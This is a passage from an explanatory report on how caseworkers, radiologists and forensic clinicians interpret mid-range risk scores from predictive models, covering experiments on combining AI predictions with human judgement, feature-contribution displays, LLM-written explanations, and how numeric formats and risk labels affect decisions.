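The experiment also doesn't show that mid-range risk scores do harm, because "uncertain" here means a probability that isn't close to 0 or 100 percent. A score of 12 in Douglas County probably means a 5 to 10 percent chance of placement in foster care, which would fall in the AI's lowest band, where predictions helped. On the Colorado scales, only scores near the top mean probabilities between 20 and 60 percent. The comparison is loose, because the chest findings were much more common than foster care placement. But if staff make the radiologists' mistake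 at the same probabilities, the experiment is a reason to worry about how they use a score of 20.

### Why the uncertain predictions did harm

A person who combined the evidence perfectly could not do worse, on average, with more of it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for the errors that would produce this pattern. They described each radiologist's final estimate as a weighted sum:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \times \log(\text{AI's multiplier}) + d \times \log(\text{own odds})$$

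The AI's multiplier is the factor by which its prediction should change the odds, like the 0.41 in the child welfare example. Someone who weighed everything correctly would have $b = d = 1$ and would use a multiplier that accounted for what they had already seen. In the best-fitting version of the model, $b$ was 0.26 and $d$ was 0.88, meaning the radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of full weight and their own judgement nearly full weight.

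Giving the AI's prediction too little weight can't explain the harm by itself, because a radiologist who moves only a quarter of the way towards the right answer still ends up closer to it. The harm came from a second error. Radiologists treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading.

Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow, judges it harmless and puts the chance of disease at 10 percent. An AI detects the same shadow and gives a score of 40 percent. Since the base rate is about 15 percent, that score looks like evidence that multiplies the odds of disease by nearly 4. Even if the radiologist gave it only a quarter of its full weight, the estimate would rise to about 14 percent. But the radiologist had already taken the shadow into account, so it may be right to leave the estimate at 10 percent. If the AI usually gives dangerous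 shadows of this kind 60 percent or more, a score of 40 percent is a reason to lower the estimate.

The data fit this account. When the AI predicted a probability between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists who saw the prediction reported higher probabilities than those who didn't, though combining the evidence correctly would have led them to report lower ones. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5 percent of readings, treating the prediction as independent would push a radiologist in the wrong direction. In those readings, access to the AI moved radiologists about 4 percentage points further from the panel's answer. In the quarter of readings where, according to the theory, the AI should clearly help, it moved them 9.5 points closer. The researchers did not register this model before the experiment, so the explanation is less secure than the basic finding that uncertain predictions made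 diagnoses worse.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) build a general theory around the same error. In their model, whether AI advice improves or impairs a person's decisions depends on how capable the AI is and how much its knowledge overlaps with the person's.

The same people can therefore both neglect and overuse predictions. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight when it added information and too much when it repeated what they knew. Child welfare staff could easily do the same. A Douglas County team that reads a long family history, decides to investigate and then sees a 17 may treat the score as a second opinion that confirms its view, even though the score comes largely from the same history. Staff in the transcripts never questioned a score that matched their decision, though that is when they are most likely to count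 the same evidence twice. A team that ignores a 12 at least avoids this double counting.

Caseworkers share less evidence with the Colorado models than radiologists share with the AI. The Colorado models don't use the current allegation, which caseworkers have, whereas radiologists and the AI both have the most important piece of evidence. This may be one reason why access to a score reduced harm in the unnamed county, while access to the AI didn't help the radiologists on average.

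### Dividing cases between the AI and the radiologist

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should read which X-rays. Each case could go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. A radiologist costs about $10 per patient, and they assumed the AI costs nothing. They inferred from radiologists' treatment choices that a typical radiologist regards a false positive as half as bad as a false negative. Under the threshold formula, a radiologist with that view should act when the chance of disease is above 33 percent.

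For cloudy areas in the lungs, who should read each case depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If it costs less than $100, the AI should read almost every case. As the cost rises, radiologists should read more, up to about half of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. When the AI is confident that a condition is absent, it does better alone than a radiologist who sees its prediction and partly disregards it. When the AI is uncertain, a radiologist does better without seeing its prediction, which leaves few cases in which the two should work together.

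Agarwal and colleagues point out that this conclusion depends on the radiologists' errors. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist assisted by the AI. Better training might reduce these errors, though the participants had already read about the AI's accuracy and looked at 50 examples of its predictions.

Whether it is a mistake to ignore a mid-range score also depends on how good the AI is, and estimates of that vary with the standard used. The AI beat 78 percent of the radiologists when measured against the expert panel, but only 43 percent when measured against the average judgement of the other participants, made with the clinical history. Radiologists may score better on the second standard if they make the same mistakes as their colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues find that the pattern of help and harm holds under several different standards,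 but a hospital deciding whether to let an AI read X-rays alone would want to know which figure is closer to the truth. The hospital would also be using a much newer AI than CheXpert, and a newer AI should leave fewer uncertain cases.

A child welfare agency couldn't adopt this division as it stands, because the law requires some investigations whatever the score and the model doesn't take the allegation into account. But the finding about uncertain predictions suggests that showing staff a score is not always better than showing them nothing.

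### Have other studies found the same thing?

The closest thing to a replication is an online experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026). Participants judged whether statements were true or false, and were shown an AI's estimate of the chance that each statement was true. The researchers used the results to predict how well five ways of dividing the work between people and the AI would perform. In a second experiment, all five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the result.

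As in radiology, people made too little use of confident predictions, and the best arrangement let the AI decide those cases alone. Uncertain predictions added very little, but they did not do the harm they did in radiology. When people handled only the uncertain cases, they were about equally accurate with and without the AI's estimate. When they had to decide every case, seeing the estimates helped, but three levels (roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true") worked about as well as the exact probability. For this task, people lost almost nothing by not knowing exactly where in the middle a prediction fell.

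People also underused predictions for different reasons in the two experiments. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, while the fact-checkers gave it about the right weight but were too confident in their own judgement, which had the same effect on their answers. An agency would need to know which problem it had before trying to correct it. Telling staff how accurate the model is would help if they give its predictions too little weight, but overconfident staff would need to be shown how often they are wrong themselves.

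Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found some support for the importance of self-knowledge in the original radiology data. Because the paper reanalyzes data from the same 227 radiologists, it can't independently confirm the experiment. It covers 15 findings instead of two, and average accuracy was 90.1 percent without the AI and 90.6 percent with it. Most of the findings are so rare that someone who answered "absent" every time would probably have been right about 95 percent of the time. This is a good reason to consider the consequences of errors and the thresholds for decisions as well as accuracy.

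Martin compared radiologists who were equally accurate without the AI. Those whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy gained more from using it, with each standard deviation of closer match associated with about half a percentage point of extra gain. The association was weaker in some alternative analyses, and it doesn't prove that teaching people to judge their own accuracy would help. It is consistent with the worked example, where a team has to know how far to trust its own estimate of 15 percent before it can decide how much a score of 8 should change it.

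Experience may change how people use predictions, too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists at first rejected 30 percent of the clots that the AI flagged, but only 12 percent by the second year. Patients' death rates didn't change. Radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have started checking it less carefully. The study compares scans that the AI flagged with scans that it didn't, so it can't show how radiologists would have treated a mid-range probability.

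Decisions about uncertain cases are also the hardest to mark right or wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI that the researchers had chosen for its mistakes. The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 percent, measured against the labels in a public database. Three radiology specialists and trainees then graded the same images and found 23 of the 50 indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the apparent benefit had come from images with no clear right answer, and whether the students seemed to rely on the AI too much depended on how the researchers classified those images. A study of whether caseworkers were wrong to ignore a score of 12 would have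 the same problem, because placement in foster care is only a rough guide to which children needed an investigation.

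## What would reasons add to the number?

Reasons would show whether a mid-range score comes from an unremarkable record or from strong facts that cancel each other out. Child welfare staff in Colorado and Pennsylvania told researchers they wanted such reasons, and those in Pennsylvania wanted them partly to make sense of mid-range scores. Most of the evidence is about what staff said would help, which is a weaker test than whether their decisions improved.

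### Two children with the same score

A feature contribution is the amount by which one piece of information raises or lowers a particular prediction. Contributions are easy to calculate for a logistic regression, the kind of model both Colorado tools use, because it adds up its features before turning the total into a probability. That total is the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), and it equals a baseline plus one contribution for each feature:

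$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{baseline} + \sum_j b_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the child's value on a feature, $\bar{x}_j$ is the average value in the reference population, and $b_j$ is the feature's weight. The baseline is the log-odds for an imaginary child who is average on every feature. Each feature's contribution is its weight times the child's difference from the average.

Suppose a model has four features, with weights invented for this example, and a baseline log-odds of −2.6, which is a chance of about 7 percent. Each earlier report adds 0.3, an earlier placement in care adds 1.2, each year of age subtracts 0.1, and each month since the last report subtracts 0.05. The average child is 8 years old and has three earlier reports, the last of them 12 months ago. One child in ten has had an earlier placement.

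| Feature | First child | Contribution | Second child | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reports | 3 | 0 | 6 | +0.90 |
| Earlier placement | No | −0.12 | Yes | +1.08 |
| Age | 7 | +0.10 | 16 | −0.80 |
| Months since last report | 10 | +0.10 | 34 | −1.10 |
| Total | | +0.08 | | +0.08 |

Both children have log-odds of −2.52, or a 7.4 percent chance, so both might score 12. The first has a typical record for a reported child. The second has been in care and has six earlier reports, but is nearly an adult, and nobody has reported the family for almost three years.

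A caseworker who saw how much each fact contributed to the second child's score would know what to check. The 34-month gap is reassuring only if the county would have heard about any trouble. If the family spent that time in another state, reports made there might be missing from the records. Replacing the 34 months with the average of 12 raises the child's chance to 19 percent, while replacing the placement with its average value lowers it to about 3 percent. Replacing any one of the first child's facts with its average leaves that child's chance between 6.8 and 8.3 percent.

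If the weights are right, 7.4 percent of children like the second will enter care, the same share as children like the first, despite the conflict in the second record. But the second estimate is less precise, because an error in a weight changes the estimate more for a child who is far from the average. If each weight is typically off by a fifth, and the errors are independent, a typical error moves the first child's chance by about a quarter of a percentage point, while the second child's chance could easily be anywhere from 5 to 11 percent.

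### When a neutral score has an informative reason

A score that matches the base rate gives a team no reason to change its estimate, but one of the contributions behind the score might. Suppose a team knows about the second child's age, placement and six reports but has overlooked the long gap. It puts the chance of harm at 15 percent and investigates any report above 10 percent. The gap's contribution of −1.10 multiplies the odds by about 0.33, which lowers the team's estimate to roughly 5.5 percent. If the gap is real, the team should screen the report out.

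The team could not have learned this from the score of 12 alone. In the total, the gap is offset by the placement and the earlier reports, which the team had already counted. A list of contributions lets people separate what is new to them from what they already know. The radiologists who treated a prediction from the same X-ray as independent evidence had no such list. Experiments would have to test whether people would use one this carefully.

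For the first child, the team would learn from the list that nothing in the records is unusual and that the decision depends on the new allegation. That is more useful than "I don't know", which is how some staff may have read a mid-range score. But a poorly designed screen could easily obscure this by stretching each child's longest bar to fill the available space. The first child's −0.12 would then look as important as the second child's −1.10.

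### Sibyl

Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) built Sibyl, a display of this kind, with screeners in Larimer County, Colorado. The county was introducing a model with 461 features and a 1-to-20 score, much like the one in Douglas County. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led development of the Douglas County tool, helped design Sibyl.

The researchers first asked three teams to decide on seven to nine past reports each, with a score but no reasons. They identified four problems:

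- Teams did not trust the model, and tended to disregard a score that contradicted their intuition.
- They had no clear way to resolve a disagreement with it. Some ignored the score, and others tried to justify it by guessing how the model worked.
- They were unsure what the score predicted or how to use it.
- They worried that a number would discourage critical thinking.

Zytek and colleagues quote comments about scores that seemed too high or too low, and about scores in general, but they report no complaints about mid-range scores. One team said it didn't know "enough of what the score means" and wished it knew "how we got to the score". A list of contributions shows how the score was reached, but not what it means.

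The researchers then designed five displays. They dropped one, which showed similar past cases, before the main test because screeners thought it could lead to bad decisions. They tested the other four on 12 data or social scientists and then on 13 screeners. Participants read descriptions of up to seven reports, saw a score and the displays for each, made a decision, and said which displays had helped.

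| Display | What it showed | Helpful to screeners | Helpful to non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-specific details | The contribution of each factor | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Sandbox | How the score would change if the facts were different | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Factor distributions | Typical facts for past children with a given score, and how many entered care | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Factor importance | Which factors matter most to the model overall | 0% | 0% |

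The percentages are shares of the 73 cases that screeners analysed and the 75 that non-experts analysed. Contributions had by far the highest percentages, but they were also on the page that opened first, and screeners were used to deciding within minutes. Screeners also knew the format, since they already spent much of each meeting listing "risk factors" and "protective factors".

The result for factor distributions counts slightly against the idea that staff mainly lack a reference point. That display showed the share of children with each score who later entered care, and screeners found it helpful in only a fifth of cases. But it also included a lot of other detail, which screeners had said was too much to take in during a decision. A single percentage next to the score might have helped more often.

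Screeners said they had relied on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 15.6 percent of cases, compared with 46.4 percent for non-experts. When screeners explained why they trusted a prediction, about half of their answers mentioned the listed factors. Five of these answers were about the number of factors, such as "Very few risk factors", which is roughly what a screener would notice about the first child in the example. The most common reason, given in ten answers, was that the score agreed with the screener's own view. Douglas County's caseworkers had judged scores in much the same way.

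The study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. The descriptions came from real reports, but the researchers generated synthetic data for the scores to protect privacy, so there were no true outcomes to compare decisions with. The study also had no group that saw only the score. It is good evidence that screeners prefer contributions over the three alternatives, but it does not report results for mid-range scores separately.

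### What staff in Allegheny County wanted

The complaint about mid-range scores is stronger in Allegheny County than in Douglas County. In July 2021, when staff had used the tool for nearly five years, researchers observed work at Allegheny's call-screening office and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. Six of the 13 said they did not know what medium scores (10 to 14) meant or did not find them helpful (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*).

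In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) drew on the same visits and reported that staff "generally disregarded" these scores. One call screener said supervisors also had the most trouble with them, and quoted one who swore about the "yellow reports". Staff saw this as a missed opportunity. All four supervisors and four call screeners said they used the score when they were unsure or, in one case, pressed for time, so they would have welcomed guidance when the score was 12. They wanted more than "just a number" from the tool, including context to help them interpret mid-range scores.

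This is the most direct support for giving reasons, and it shows that the problem can outlast a tool's first months. But it relies on what staff said, which may not match what they did. One call screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation, then changed one in front of them after seeing a high score. Staff may also have underestimated the influence of medium scores, and not all of them treated those scores as meaningless. One caseworker called an 11 low but recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and dental problems.

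Another explanation for the trouble with medium scores is that they gave staff no advice. The screen sorted scores into low, medium and high risk, and Cheng and colleagues found that staff took "low" as advice to screen out and "high" as advice to screen in. If the lack of advice was the main problem, a list of reasons would help only when one of them favoured a decision.

Most staff knew very little about how the tool worked. Their training had been brief and years earlier, and the county deliberately told them little about the model so that they would not manipulate its inputs, even though it published detailed documentation online. Staff made up for this by experimenting. They bet on scores, compared notes across their desks, and sometimes ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Some of what they concluded was right:

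| What staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More earlier reports raise the score | Correct |
| Younger children get higher scores | Largely correct |
| More people on a report raise the score | Correct for parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but more children lowered it |
| Receiving public benefits raises the score | The model stopped using benefit records in November 2018 |
| The allegation has no effect | The model had used broad categories of allegation since 2018 |

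A list of contributions would have corrected the last three beliefs. It might also have helped a supervisor who reran the tool on a report and saw the score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. The supervisor could have compared the two lists to see which input had changed, if any had. Unexplained changes like this made some staff think the tool was unreliable.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, discussed ten possible redesigns with 12 of the staff. Six of the eight people who saw a list of factors the tool did and did not use found it helpful. Six of seven found a prompt showing factors they might have missed at least somewhat helpful. They also wanted to know how much each factor counted. One call screener said that a label like "the mother's fourth referral" was no use without the content of those referrals, because all four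 could be complaints from the same neighbour about children playing outside.

The most popular idea was to let staff remove facts or people from the calculation. All eight people who discussed it liked it. They wanted to leave out deceased relatives, for example, or a father's prison sentence from ten years ago. To prevent abuse, they suggested showing supervisors both the original and the adjusted score.

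None of this involved a working prototype, and a described feature can sound better than it turns out to be. The sandbox that Larimer County screeners used also let them change the facts, but it helped in only 16.4 percent of cases. That sandbox only let screeners explore a score, though, while the Allegheny version would have let staff correct it.

### Where contributions mislead

Screeners in Larimer County found some of the listed factors confusing. The display counted missing birth dates for two parents as a large protective factor, which one participant could not believe. A missing date may well be associated with lower placement rates in the data, perhaps because the agency knows little about the family, but it doesn't make the child safer. Others had trouble with factors marked "true" or "false", so the designers rewrote "child has siblings: false" as "child does not have siblings".

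Comparing each child with an average causes a subtler problem. In one of Sibyl's examples, a child's two past referrals lower the score because the average referred child has more, but a screener sees them as a warning sign. Both views are right, relative to different baselines. In the four-feature example, two earlier reports contribute −0.3 compared with the average of three, and +0.6 compared with no earlier reports.

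This matters most for ordinary records, where every feature is close to its average and a small shift in the average can change a contribution's sign. In the example, the first child's three reports contribute nothing, but in a wealthier county with an average of one report, they would contribute +0.6 and the baseline would be 0.6 lower. The child's total would stay the same, but the list would show the caseworker the reports as a reason to worry. A screen that shows contributions should therefore identify the comparison group. A comparison with children who have no history might be easier to understand.

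Overlapping features can hide a strong piece of evidence or make an ordinary record look contradictory. The Douglas County model counts past allegations over four overlapping periods, so an allegation made last month appears in all four counts. If each count adds 0.15, the screen shows four minor contributions instead of one substantial contribution of 0.6. A regression can also give overlapping features opposite signs, such as +0.8 for the past year and −0.5 for the past two years. The list would then show the same allegation as both raising and lowering the score.

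Zytek and colleagues had a similar problem with age, which their model used both as a number and as a set of age groups. They combined the overlapping factors and added up their contributions. An agency could do the same for all the factors that describe a family's earlier reports. Without this step, comparing the sizes of contributions does not reliably distinguish the two kinds of mid-range score.

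Contributions also don't show what caused the risk. Some Larimer County screeners wanted to know what they could change about a child's circumstances to reduce the risk, but the model can't be used to find that out. An earlier placement may raise a score because it harmed the child, because the family's original problems persist, or because agencies watch such families more closely.

The most serious omission is the current allegation, which the Colorado models don't use. A report of a severe injury could therefore come with a list of small contributions to the score, which a hurried team might take as reassurance about the injury. Allegheny County's model uses the allegation only as a broad category, such as "Neglect" or "Physical Altercation", which leaves out most of what staff consider in deciding. Any list of reasons should be clearly labeled as covering only the records and, at most,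 the type of allegation.

### What-if questions

A counterfactual explanation describes how the prediction would change if some of the facts were different. In a logistic regression, the change in a feature needed to reach a particular log-odds $t$ from the current log-odds $z$ is

$$\Delta x_j = \frac{t - z}{b_j}$$

A 10 percent threshold corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2. Both children in the example are at −2.52, and each further report adds 0.3, so one more report would raise either child's predicted risk to 9.8 percent, and two more would raise it to 12.8 percent. The statement "Two more reports would put this child above the threshold" helps explain a score of 12, because it shows how close the score is to a decision. But it is identical for both children, so it doesn't show whether a child's record is ordinary or conflicting.

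Questions about facts already in the record work better. Without the earlier placement, the second child's chance would fall from 7.4 to 2.4 percent, so the team has reason to look more closely at that placement. Sibyl's sandbox automatically reversed every yes-or-no fact. For the first child, who has never been in care, it would show that an earlier placement would raise the chance to 21 percent, which is true of the model but irrelevant to the child.

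Larimer County screeners worried that people would read the sandbox as advice about what to do for a family. A change in the score shows how the model would score a different record, and the child's actual risk may not change with it. The screeners thought the sandbox would be more useful to supervisors reviewing decisions afterwards. Some pointed out that it gave much the same information as the list of contributions.

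### Similar past cases

Another approach is to show what happened to children in earlier cases who had similar records. Kawakami and colleagues discussed with staff a design that showed the three nearest matches. Six of nine people thought such a display would be at least somewhat useful, partly because it could make decisions more consistent or help them justify a recommendation. But one supervisor objected, "It's not this case", and a call screener feared that basing decisions on past cases would entrench old biases.

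Three matches are also too few to represent the risk accurately, and this problem is worse for mid-range scores. If 7 percent of similar children enter care, then about 80 percent of the time none of three randomly chosen matches will have entered care, and the display will make the risk look like zero. The rest of the time, at least one of the three will have, and the risk will look like 33 percent or higher. More than a quarter of the time, even a child with a 35 percent chance of entering care would get three matches who never did.

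A count of similar cases may be more useful than their stories. The first child in the example probably has many close matches, while few 16-year-olds have a past placement, six reports and a three-year gap. Another design by Kawakami and colleagues counted the past cases close to the current one and, if the case was unusual, warned staff and listed the features that made it so. Staff preferred this to a curve showing the range of possible scores, which several expected to ignore. One recalled a child whose low score didn't account for services provided by another county, the kind of gap such a warning might reveal.

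A warning that a child's record is unusual would distinguish many mid-range scores based on conflicting records from those based on ordinary ones. It would miss conflicts that are common and flag some unusual records that contain no conflict. It would also depend on which features are used to judge how similar two children are, and staff doubted that county records captured the right ones. One supervisor saw no need for a warning that a report named no perpetrator, since anyone reading the report could see that.

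### Reasons written as sentences

A language model can turn a table of contributions into a short paragraph. This would suit caseworkers, who discuss families in words and have little time for charts. *How good is my story?* (2024) cites a pilot study in which participants preferred such narratives to plots of contributions on several measures.

In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to describe the features that contributed most to a prediction, in the style of a few sample narratives. GPT-4o also graded the results for accuracy, completeness and style, while a word count determined the grade for conciseness. The researchers generated 2,197 narratives about house prices, poisonous mushrooms, malicious PDF files and students' results. Narratives written with the best combination of samples averaged 15.0 out of 16. No caseworkers or other users took part in the study.

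Some of the sample narratives handle opposing evidence well. In one, a mushroom's lack of odour and broad gills make it less likely to be poisonous, but its brown spore print makes it more likely. This structure would suit the second child: "The earlier placement and six reports raise the risk, but the child's age and the long gap since the last report lower it."

But the first child's narrative could have the same structure: "The child's age and the recent report raise the risk, but the absence of an earlier placement lowers it." This is consistent with the contributions, but a reader would think that the evidence was in conflict when there is hardly any evidence either way. By Zytek and colleagues' standard, a narrative can be complete without giving the size of each contribution, as long as it gives each feature's value and direction. Both sentences could come close to full marks once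 they included the missing values, yet a caseworker could not tell from them which child had the unusual record.

A better narrative for the first child would include the fact that nothing in the record is far from average. The language model can write this only if it is given the averages. An earlier set of prompts, in *LLMs for XAI* (2024), included each feature's average value, and one had an instruction to compare the feature's value with it. In the *Explingo* tests, the grader had no information about what was typical, which is probably why narratives about PDF files that used phrases like "the larger file size" got an accuracy score of zero. Newer language models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did, but even a perfect one can't determine whether six reports are a lot without data on how many most children have.

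Language models may also add explanations of their own. *How good is my story?* uses a second language model to extract the claims in a narrative and compare them with the original contributions. This can catch a wrong number or direction, but it can't verify an assumption that was never in the table, such as a statement that a family with no reports for three years "has become more stable". A caseworker needs to check that assumption for the second child, because the family may have been living in another state.

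## Does the way a score is displayed change how it is read?

Display format affects how clinicians read the risk that a psychiatric patient will become violent. In one experiment, nearly twice as many clinicians refused to discharge a patient when the risk was written as "20 out of every 100" as when it was written as "20% chance". Labels are a bigger problem, because the middle category starts at a 5 percent chance in one system and 30 percent in another. None of these experiments gave caseworkers a mid-range score, so the case for redesigning how a screen displays a score of 12 rests partly on inference.

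### Percentages and frequencies

Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, studied how forensic psychologists and psychiatrists judge the chance that a patient will harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. They mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied.

In research described in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005), clinicians read another expert's estimate of a patient's risk of violence and decided whether to discharge him. When the estimate was that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41 percent refused. When it was that similar patients had a 20 percent chance of doing so, only 21 percent refused. The paper attributes the difference to what people picture. In follow-up studies, the percentage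 brought to mind one person who was unlikely to hurt anyone, while the frequency brought to mind frightening images of violent patients.

The risk was the same in both groups, so for about one clinician in five, the wording alone seems to have determined whether Mr. Jones fell above or below the decision threshold. The experiment can't show which group was right.

When clinicians estimated risk themselves, they gave lower estimates on a frequency scale than on a probability scale. But they judged a patient with any given estimate to be a higher risk if the estimate came from the frequency scale.

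The effect may not apply to everyone. *Communicating Violence Risk* (Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2002) surveyed 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. Frequencies and vivid descriptions of the violence each made the psychologists more cautious, but only if they worked in a forensic facility. Caseworkers might respond more like the psychologists in forensic facilities because they also deal with serious harm every day, but this is a guess.

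The outcome a score describes also affects how people respond to it. *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in which people were more likely to commit someone after reading "26 percent likely to be violent" than after reading "74 percent likely to be nonviolent".

Staff would therefore probably worry more if they read "7 in 100 children like this enter foster care" than if they read "a 7 percent chance of placement". The first wording might be useful if they would otherwise ignore the number. But using it on every screen could make staff more cautious at every score, including those at which they already investigate too often.

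An agency that shows scores as frequencies should at least use the same denominator for every child. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over one with 1 in 10, even though they knew the odds were worse. A screen that showed "7 in 100" for one child and "1 in 10" for the next could mislead staff in the same way.

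### Rank or probability

A score of 12 out of 20 is a rank, so staff can't turn it into a frequency without knowing the placement rate that goes with it. They may instead judge the risk by the score's position on the dial. Slovic and colleagues found something similar when clinicians gave their own estimates. The clinicians judged the same patients less likely to do harm when the response scale had more options among the small probabilities. Neither teaching clinicians how to make such judgements nor asking them for frequencies removed the effect.

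The clinicians were choosing a number, whereas caseworkers read one. But if the layout of a scale can change an expert's own estimate, it could easily affect how someone interprets an unfamiliar score.

Showing probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100 percent would make low risks hard to tell apart. In the unnamed Colorado county, the probabilities for all scores from 1 to 15 fall between 0 and 14 percent. A child with a 2 percent chance would appear almost next to one with a 7 percent chance, although the second child's risk is three and a half times as high. A scale that stopped at 50 percent would separate them better, as long as staff noticed where it stopped.

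### What to compare the number with

Hsee's experiments with consumer products suggest that a percentage is easier to judge next to another percentage, but the choice of comparison can change the judgement. In *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?*, Hilton, Carter and colleagues (2008) asked 60 forensic clinicians to describe in words the risk posed by groups of violent offenders. The clinicians' descriptions of one group changed when they compared it with another.

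A 7 percent chance of placement looks ordinary if the average reported child has the same chance. It looks alarming next to the rate for all children in the county, most of whom have never been reported, and mild next to the 35 percent chance that goes with a score of 20 in Douglas County. All three comparisons would be accurate, but the comparison with the average reported child seems best for screening, because staff are deciding which reported children to investigate.

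### Pictures and ranges

An icon array shows a probability as a grid of figures, so a 7 percent chance appears as 100 figures with 7 in a different colour. Because this pictures a frequency, it might make people more cautious in the same way as "7 in 100", or even more so if the effect comes from what they imagine. Seeing the other 93 figures could offset this, but the jelly bean experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would, since people there knew how many other beans were in the bowl.

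A dot plot can show how precise an estimate is by dividing the plausible estimates into twenty equal parts and drawing a dot for each. In the four-feature example, two children both had a 7.4 percent chance of placement, one with an ordinary record and the other with strong facts that cancelled out. If each model weight is typically off by a fifth and the errors follow a bell curve, the first child's dots would all be between about 7 and 8 percent. The second child's would be more spread out, with about 4 of the 20 above a decision threshold of 10 percent.

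The dot plot would show a caseworker that the second estimate is less certain, which "7 percent" alone would not. However, a hurried reader might take 4 dots out of 20 to mean that the child has a 20 percent chance of entering care. Showing an icon array on the same screen would make this mistake more likely, because the icons and the dots stand for different things.

A range in plain text, such as "7 percent, plausibly 5 to 11", is simpler than a curve showing the possible scores. People in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments were generally more willing to use a forecast that came with a range. But several staff in Allegheny County expected to ignore such a curve, so text may be the better choice for a meeting that spends a few minutes on each family.

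### Where "medium" comes from

Many agencies avoid these choices by showing a label. The model still produces a continuous probability, so somebody has to decide where "low" ends and "medium" begins.

One way to turn a probability into a risk category is to use fixed cutoffs. FoVOx (Forensic Psychiatry and Violence Oxford) estimates the chance that a patient will commit a violent crime after discharge from forensic psychiatric care. It classes a two-year risk under 5 percent as low, 5 to 20 percent as medium, and over 20 percent as high.

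Another method is to divide the ranking into bands. The western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied uses five labels, colored from green to red. A yellow "medium" label there means that a child is near the middle of the ranking, but by itself it doesn't show the child's chance of placement.

The two methods can put very different shares of people in the middle range. The FoVOx figures below come from *A Clinical Feasibility Study of the Forensic Psychiatry and Violence Oxford (FoVOx)* (Cornish, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) and *Assessment of violence risk in 440 psychiatric patients in China* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2021). Zhong, Yu and colleagues calculated FoVOx scores for 101 of the 440 patients.

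| Tool and sample | Below medium | Medium | Above medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western county, 12,243 observations | 51% | 15% | 35% |
| FoVOx, 84 patients | 14% | 66% | 20% |
| FoVOx, patients in China | 17% | 75% | 6% |

In the western county, "medium" is the least common of the five labels. FoVOx, however, rates most patients "medium", so a clinician who ignores that label is ignoring the tool's result for most patients.

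That clinician would also be ignoring the group that commits most of the violence. Sivak, Forsman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, tested FoVOx on 767 patients in Sweden. Of those who committed a violent crime within two years of discharge, 68 percent had been in the medium band, with a predicted risk between 5 and 20 percent, and 22 percent had been above it. In the study by Cornish and colleagues, 8 of the 12 patients known to have committed a violent offence had also been rated medium risk.

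This can happen even when the model works, because a large group at modest risk can commit more violence in total than a small group at high risk. The risk for each patient in the large group may still be too low to justify keeping them in hospital.

### What a label leaves out

A patient with a 6 percent chance of violence and one with a 19 percent chance are both "medium" on FoVOx, although the second patient's risk is more than three times the first's. A patient with a 21 percent chance is "high", although that risk is almost the same as 19 percent.

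The lost detail matters most when staff have evidence of their own. Suppose a clinician would oppose discharge if the chance of violence were above 20 percent, and then learns something that doubles the odds. The patient who started at 6 percent rises to about 11 percent, so the clinician should still support discharge, but the patient who started at 19 percent rises to about 32 percent, so the clinician should oppose it. Someone who saw only "medium" could not tell these patients apart.

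Labels can also hide gaps in a patient's record. When information is missing, the FoVOx calculator gives a range instead of a single figure. This happened for 15 patients in the study by Cornish and colleagues, and four of the ranges crossed a boundary between bands. Clinicians received the higher label in those cases. This is cautious, but a clinician who sees "medium" can't tell from the label whether it comes from a complete record or from a range that is partly in the low band.

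Even with complete records, two people may score the same person differently. Blais, Babchishin and Hanson (2021), in *Improving Our Risk Communication*, estimate this error for BARR-2002R, a tool that predicts reoffending by men with a history of sexual offences. Its scores run from −2 to 8, with a standard deviation of 2.20, and they put the agreement between raters at 0.84:

$$\text{standard error} = 2.20\sqrt{1-0.84} = 0.88$$

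A difference of one point between raters is therefore unremarkable, but for a man near a boundary it would change the label.

### How much "moderate" varies

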